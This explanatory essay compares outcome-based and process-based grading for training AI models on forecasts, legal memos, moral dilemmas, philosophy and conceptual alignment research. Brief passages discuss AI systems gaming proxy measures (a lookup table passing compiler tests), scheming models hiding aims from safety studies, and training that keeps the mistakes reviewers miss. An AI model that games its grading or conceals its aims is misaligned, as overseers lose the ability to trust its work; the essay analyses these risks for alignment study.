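This method works best for short-term forecasts. To test ten-year forecasts the same way, a developer would have to train a separate model only on data from more than ten years ago, which Carlsmith notes would cost far more. He also says that business strategies have measurable results, such as profit, but these take years to arrive and there are few of them to learn from.

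Late outcomes help less with decisions than with forecasts. A forecast can be checked against what happened, but judging a decision also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. If the woman moves her father and he is miserable, nobody can observe how he would have fared at home. Companies can sometimes get around this by trying two strategies on similar groups of customers, but she can't, because she is deciding for only one person.

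### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers could avoid grading open-ended answers if training on mathematics also made models better at everything else. There is good evidence that skills can carry over from one checkable subject to another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) limited a 7-billion-parameter model's later training to logic puzzles. The upper limit of its performance on a set of hard mathematical olympiad problems still rose from 16% to 36%. Their method included a bonus for unusual correct solutions, so ordinary outcome rewards might have achieved less.

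*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight models that did well in mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or extended their abilities on other tasks, while those trained to imitate solutions often got worse at them. A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined.

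Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training on one set of problems makes some strategies more likely, and these preferences spread to other tasks that resemble the training problems. Let *M* be the strategies that work on a new task *x*, and *S* the strategies that training favored most, counting each training problem in proportion to its similarity to *x*. If π₀ gives the probabilities before training, then in an idealized case the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

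$$P_{\text{after}}(M \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M \mid x)}{\pi_0(S \mid x)}.$$

In an invented example, suppose a user asks a question with a false premise, and only challenging the premise works. Before training, the model answers the question as posed 60% of the time, challenges the premise 30% of the time and asks for clarification 10% of the time. If every training problem had a definite answer, training favored only answering as posed. *S* and *M* then do not overlap, so the chance of a good response falls from 30% to 0. On another task, training might favor both checking each step and looking for a counterexample, which the model used 20% and 10% of the time before training. If only looking for a counterexample works, its probability rises from 10% to 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

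The formula assumes a fixed list of strategies and training that runs until the preferences settle, so real changes should be less extreme than it predicts. Cheng and colleagues found some narrowing in practice. When the Qwen model answered each of 240 questions 16 times, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 answers to the same question from before training, so training did more than remove options. The study used benchmarks and did not examine false premises like the one in the example.

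### From mathematics to conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effects of training carry over to open-ended requests. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model several times on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came from either an answer check or a reward model trained on human preferences. The last two columns of the table show how often a model judge preferred the trained model's response to another model's.

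| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer check | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

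Training on mathematics with an answer check raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, so it helped considerably with open-ended tasks. But training on conversations with a reward model raised the score to 61.2% and did about as well in mathematics as the mathematics training. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since another model with the same base, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3%.

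The gain from training on mathematics may also be smaller than it looks. Before that training, the model had learned to continue text and wasn't specialized in answering requests, so some of the improvement could come from learning to give a complete answer. Another model graded the answers, and each request was a single question, so a model could score well and still have poor judgment about a difficult decision.

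Bowkis and colleagues raise a more general doubt about this kind of evidence. People sometimes cite models' good writing as a sign that training on checkable tasks also helps with fuzzy ones. But models may write well because developers train them directly on writing, a fuzzy task that people can grade fairly well. If so, their good writing is little evidence of how they will perform on tasks that people grade badly.

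### A proposed test for philosophy

None of these studies tested philosophy or conceptual research. In August 2026, Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* proposed testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, on this kind of work. If heavy training on checkable tasks damages open-ended thinking, an earlier checkpoint might be better at philosophy than the finished model. The essay reports no results, and its author didn't know of anyone who had run such a test.

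The essay suggests starting with open-weight models that come in several versions, such as a base version, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. Trained philosophers would grade each version's best attempt out of many. They would focus more on the reasoning than on the verdict, checking whether the model noticed a trap in the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. Suggested traps include asking why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, when he did not prove that, and asking which moral theory is correct, as if philosophers had settled the matter. The versions would also forecast events whose outcomes are already known.

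There are reasons to expect grading by outcome to do damage. An answer check gives the same reward for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The essay cites a test of factual questions about people in which OpenAI's o3 made up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. Training may also reduce the variety of a model's ideas. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one family of models through four stages of training and reports that the themes, emotions and style of their stories became less varied.

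But training on checkable tasks also teaches models to keep a long argument coherent and check its steps, which philosophers need to do too. And some of the lost variety consists of bad ideas.

Even a well-run test would be hard to interpret. Developers often mix kinds of training instead of finishing one before starting the next. An early checkpoint may also have learned to imitate traces from an older reasoning model, and so have picked up some effects of reinforcement learning before undergoing any itself.

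*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) has the closest existing results and compares the base model with later versions of it. The table shows how often a judge preferred the later version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Version | Alpaca requests | PRISM conversations | Story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model after imitation | 84.3% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| Reasoning model after training on preferences | 95.2% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
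| Finished reasoning model | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 53.1% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

The intermediate version did best on all three sets, which fits the essay's hypothesis, although the difference is large only for the Alpaca requests. Training on mathematics alone hardly helped, unlike in Yin and colleagues' results. The two studies used different judges and comparisons, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The judge here was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that may simply have favored the style that preference training produces. None of the three sets tests philosophy, so the hypothesis remains open.

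### Long-range tasks and gamed measures

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought made an influential case against relying on outcomes. They point out that the tasks where help would matter most, such as policy decisions and forecasts over decades, have the least outcome data. It is much easier to learn what happens 30 minutes after a decision than 30 years after. If developers can train only on outcomes, models will become very good at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, and lag on the rest.

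People sometimes have good reason to trust a result that nobody has tested. Engineers couldn't launch trial copies of the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems to earn trust in the same way. They contrast a business adviser that learns from the profits that followed its decisions with one that learns to choose actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly.

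They also worry that AI systems could game the grading. Nobody can write down everything that makes a long-term outcome good, so developers use proxy standards that can't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system might find that the easiest way to score well is to tamper with the measurement. The lookup table that passed a compiler's tests is a small example.

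The argument about missing data is strong where outcomes are missing. The argument about gaming applies to some forms of process grading too. A supervisor who rewards actions that look good before their outcomes are known gives the adviser a reason to make bad actions look good. Stuhlmüller and Byun respond by dividing the work into small steps that people understand, which leaves less room to hide anything. But that protection comes from a procedure designed in advance, and grading the traces that reasoning models write doesn't provide it.

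It is also unclear whether the process-based approach can compete. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained on an overall measure replaced more structured ones. They hope that a process-based system could stay process-based by rejecting changes that make its parts harder to understand. A reader replied that its owners would still face strong pressure to optimize for results, but thought that reusable parts might win because many companies could share the cost of training them.

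### Two conceptions of philosophy

Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, objects to judging ethical work by its output even when the output includes a full argument. The paper concerns scholars who use AI and asks what they should disclose. It replies to people who say that a sound argument is sound however somebody produced it. According to Loi, this takes for granted that ethics is a search for moral truths, and at least two established conceptions of philosophy resist evaluation by output alone:

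- **Expressivism:** moral claims express attitudes or commitments and don't describe moral facts. Loi concludes that there is then no truth to check the output against, and what matters is how people form, test and refine their commitments.
- **The personal or existential conception:** philosophy is partly a matter of examining oneself. Socrates treated it as a discipline of self-knowledge, Kierkegaard cared about how a person relates to the truth, and Nietzsche called every great philosophy a confession by its author. The same words could then be philosophy from one person and an empty exercise from another.

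Loi takes no position on which conception is correct, but argues that philosophers haven't settled the question, so judging by output alone imposes one side's answer on everyone else.

Neither conception directly implies that developers should reward a model's trace. An expressivist can criticize a finished answer without knowing how it was written, for example because it conflicts with the woman's other commitments. The personal conception raises a bigger problem, but better grading wouldn't solve it. Loi worries that AI can produce "an argument that no agent stands behind", and there may be no such agent even when the model's trace is flawless. On this view, the woman's own thinking is what matters. A developer who accepted this view might reward advice for helping her think, which would require looking at what she does next.

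Loi applies this argument only to complex work that involves disputed methods and judgment. For simple questions in applied ethics, with clear premises and valid inferences, Loi accepts that evaluating the output may be enough.

### When the proxy answers the question

Suppose a developer trains a model to advise people like the woman, and rewards it if the parent is physically safe six months later. The measure is easy to collect, precise and relevant. But respecting a father's wish to die at home earns no reward, so the model learns to recommend a care home whenever it is safer. The developer has decided how much his wish counts, which is what the woman was asking. If the reward instead depended on whether the parent was still living where he wanted, the measure would be just as precise, but the model would learn to put his wish ahead of his safety.

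Proxies cause a different kind of problem in programming. Tests for a shipping calculator may miss a bug, but once a customer reports it, everyone can agree that it is a bug, and the developer can add a test. In the father's case, there is no independent standard that could later show the proxy to be wrong. Using several proxies doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose their weights, and that choice determines the answer.

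If a model judge replaces the measure, the grade depends on the judge's own standards. Inspecting Intelligence argues that in philosophy, training against an AI judge of quality would pull the model towards the judge's existing views. It would also narrow the model's range of ideas, one of the harms such training might be meant to fix.

The objection is weaker when the user sets the standard. If the woman says that safety has to come first and asks which nearby home has the best nursing care, a grader who puts safety first is only following her instructions. Developers also can't avoid influencing a model's values, since even their choice of training text does that. But rewarding the verdict is a particularly direct way to influence them. One developer's choice can shape the advice millions of people get, and they may never learn that anyone made that choice.

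### Process grading needs a standard too

Anyone who grades reasoning has to decide what good reasoning is, and that decision can settle the question just as a proxy for the verdict can. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) provides an example. Its models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In each round a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. One version of the reward was

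$$R = R_{\text{game}} + \beta\, R_{\text{reasoning}},$$

where β sets the importance of the reasoning score. Another model gave that score on a scale from 0 to 4, and one thing it looked for was "deontological consistency", meaning agreement with an ethics based on duties. A model that reasoned carefully about consequences could lose reward for using the wrong moral theory, even though philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Nobody had compared the judge's scores with people's moral judgments, as the paper acknowledges.

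Experts also disagree about smaller steps. Bowkis and colleagues discuss dividing a hard question into easier ones that people can grade. Some of the smaller questions are also matters of judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to a different model. Bowkis and colleagues still consider the division useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often this is true. In Recchia and colleagues' collection, reviewers disagreed about roughly a fifth of the sentences in legal arguments.

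Loi accepts that people disagree about how to judge the process. Given the full record of how a scholar worked with AI, one group of readers might look for places where the author caught the model's mistakes. Another might want evidence that the questions were the author's own, and a third might admire an inventive method that the other two find empty. Loi sees this disagreement as an advantage, because no one can fake a record that satisfies all three groups. The protection works when human readers reach separate verdicts, but reinforcement learning normally needs a single number, and averaging the three groups' grades would create a single target again.

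So process grading has no neutral standard either, but it can leave more of the question open than a reward for the verdict, which has to favor one side. A grader can require that an answer about the father state his wishes correctly, respond to the best objection and not contradict itself. People who disagree about the care home can accept all of these requirements. Good arguments for opposite conclusions received similar scores under the *MOREBENCH* rubrics, which suggests that this kind of grading is possible in practice.

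### Conceptual alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Carlsmith wants AI to do much of this research, because people may be too slow to keep up with advances in AI. Somebody then has to tell good research from bad, and he divides research into three groups according to how people can evaluate it:

- **"Number go up":** a precise measure shows whether the work succeeded, such as how well a model predicts text.
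- **"Normal science":** researchers can test ideas with experiments or check them with formal methods, as in biology and mathematics.
- **"Conceptual research":** evaluators have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing. His examples include philosophy, thinking about the long-term future and some political debates.

The grouping depends on how a result can be checked, not on how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it. Many alignment studies also count as normal science because they are experiments. Conceptual alignment research includes identifying new kinds of risk and making the overall case that a system is safe.

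Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. His "process" covers much more than a written trace, and evaluating it doesn't require grading the trace's steps. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. For an AI system, the corresponding evidence includes how developers trained it, how its behavior carries over to new tasks, and what can be learned about its aims from its internal computation.

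Carlsmith gives a simple example of such evidence. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. He suggests doing this kind of research on a large scale, with AI systems running most of the experiments, and using the results to decide how far to trust AI on conceptual questions. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to find out whether AI assistance helps people notice them.

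Carlsmith requires only that the evaluation be good enough to get research as good as the best human experts' from models capable of producing it, not that it identify the truth. He adds that this goal becomes much harder to meet if a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic even about models that aren't scheming. If people's grades are the reward, training removes the mistakes that people notice and keeps those they miss. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes in human papers. If training removed exactly the kinds they catch, a model's papers might contain fewer mistakes overall, but reviewers would miss all the mistakes that remained.

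They also doubt that success on an easier task shows much about performance on a harder one. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may not help, and nobody can confirm whether it helped without a way to grade the new experiments. This is a serious objection to relying on Carlsmith's example, because good results at levels 1 and 2 don't guarantee good results at level 3. But the evidence still has some value, especially if the same pattern holds across many subjects where people can also check the harder level.

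Their other concern is that individually sound results can add up to a misleading conclusion. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all find no sign of it. Each study would always find nothing if the model were honest, and would find nothing half the time if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that they all share a false assumption and would have found nothing whether or not the model was scheming. The probability that all ten would find nothing in a scheming model is then about 0.101, so the probability of scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. A grader who checked the studies one at a time could approve all ten without noticing that they might share a false assumption.

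In most sciences, researchers would discover a mistake like this when later experiments failed. For a claim that a powerful AI system is safe, the decisive outcome may be the harm that the research was supposed to prevent, which would come too late to serve as a grade. Developers can therefore grade many of the experiments by outcome, but people have to judge the overall safety argument by reading it and examining the systems that helped write it.

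### A forecast, a memo and a dilemma

A grader can often rely on outcomes for some parts of a task but not others, so it helps to apply the four questions to each part. The legal memo in the table is for a café owner who wants to end her lease because the landlord has ignored a leaking roof.

| Part of the task | Stated in advance? | Applies to the result alone? | Covers the whole part? | Reliable? |
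|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election: probability that a candidate wins | Yes | Yes | Only over many elections | Yes, after the vote |
| Election: explanation of the forecast | In part | No | No | Less so |
| Memo: citations and deadlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memo: prediction of the court's ruling | Yes | Yes | Only over many cases | Yes, if a court rules |
| Memo: whether she should sue | In part | No | No | Lawyers may disagree |
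| Dilemma: cost of the care home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dilemma: how much the father's wish counts | No | No | No | No agreed standard |

A grader can score the election forecast by its outcome, but needs many elections to do so reliably. Suppose the favorite has a 70% chance in each election, and the two forecasters from the rain example make the forecasts. One always says 70% and the other always says 100%. After 37 independent elections, the one who says 70% has about a 98% chance of having the better average score. With one presidential election every four years, that takes nearly 150 years.

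Forecasting 400 district races at once provides less information than forecasting 400 independent races, because a national swing affects many districts together. If the scores for any two races have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 races provide about as much information as 400/(1 + 399 × 0.1), or roughly ten, independent ones. The explanation needs separate grading, since a forecaster who picks the right winner can still be wrong about why voters chose her.

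A program could confirm that the memo's cited cases exist, that its quotations are accurate, and that the 30 days' notice the owner must give, if given on March 3, ends on April 2. A mistake in any of these can ruin the memo, so they are worth checking even though they are the easy part. A single court ruling is a much weaker check, just as a single election is. Many disputes also end in a settlement, and those that reach a judge tend to be the unclear ones, so rulings test only an unrepresentative sample of a lawyer's predictions. The advice on whether to sue depends on how much money, time and worry the owner will accept, so a grader has to read the reasons for it.

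For the woman and her father, a grader can use outcomes to check the cost of care and any factual claims, such as whether a stove switches itself off. The grader can also reject a few very bad verdicts without reading further, such as advice to lock him in the house alone. Which of the reasonable options the answer chooses shouldn't affect the grade, whatever happens later. If he stays at home and there is no fire, leaving him with the gas stove may still have been reckless. A developer could ask the woman a year later whether the advice had helped. Her answer would be useful, but people may come to accept decisions they can't undo, so it might reflect how she feels about her choice rather than whether it was a good one.
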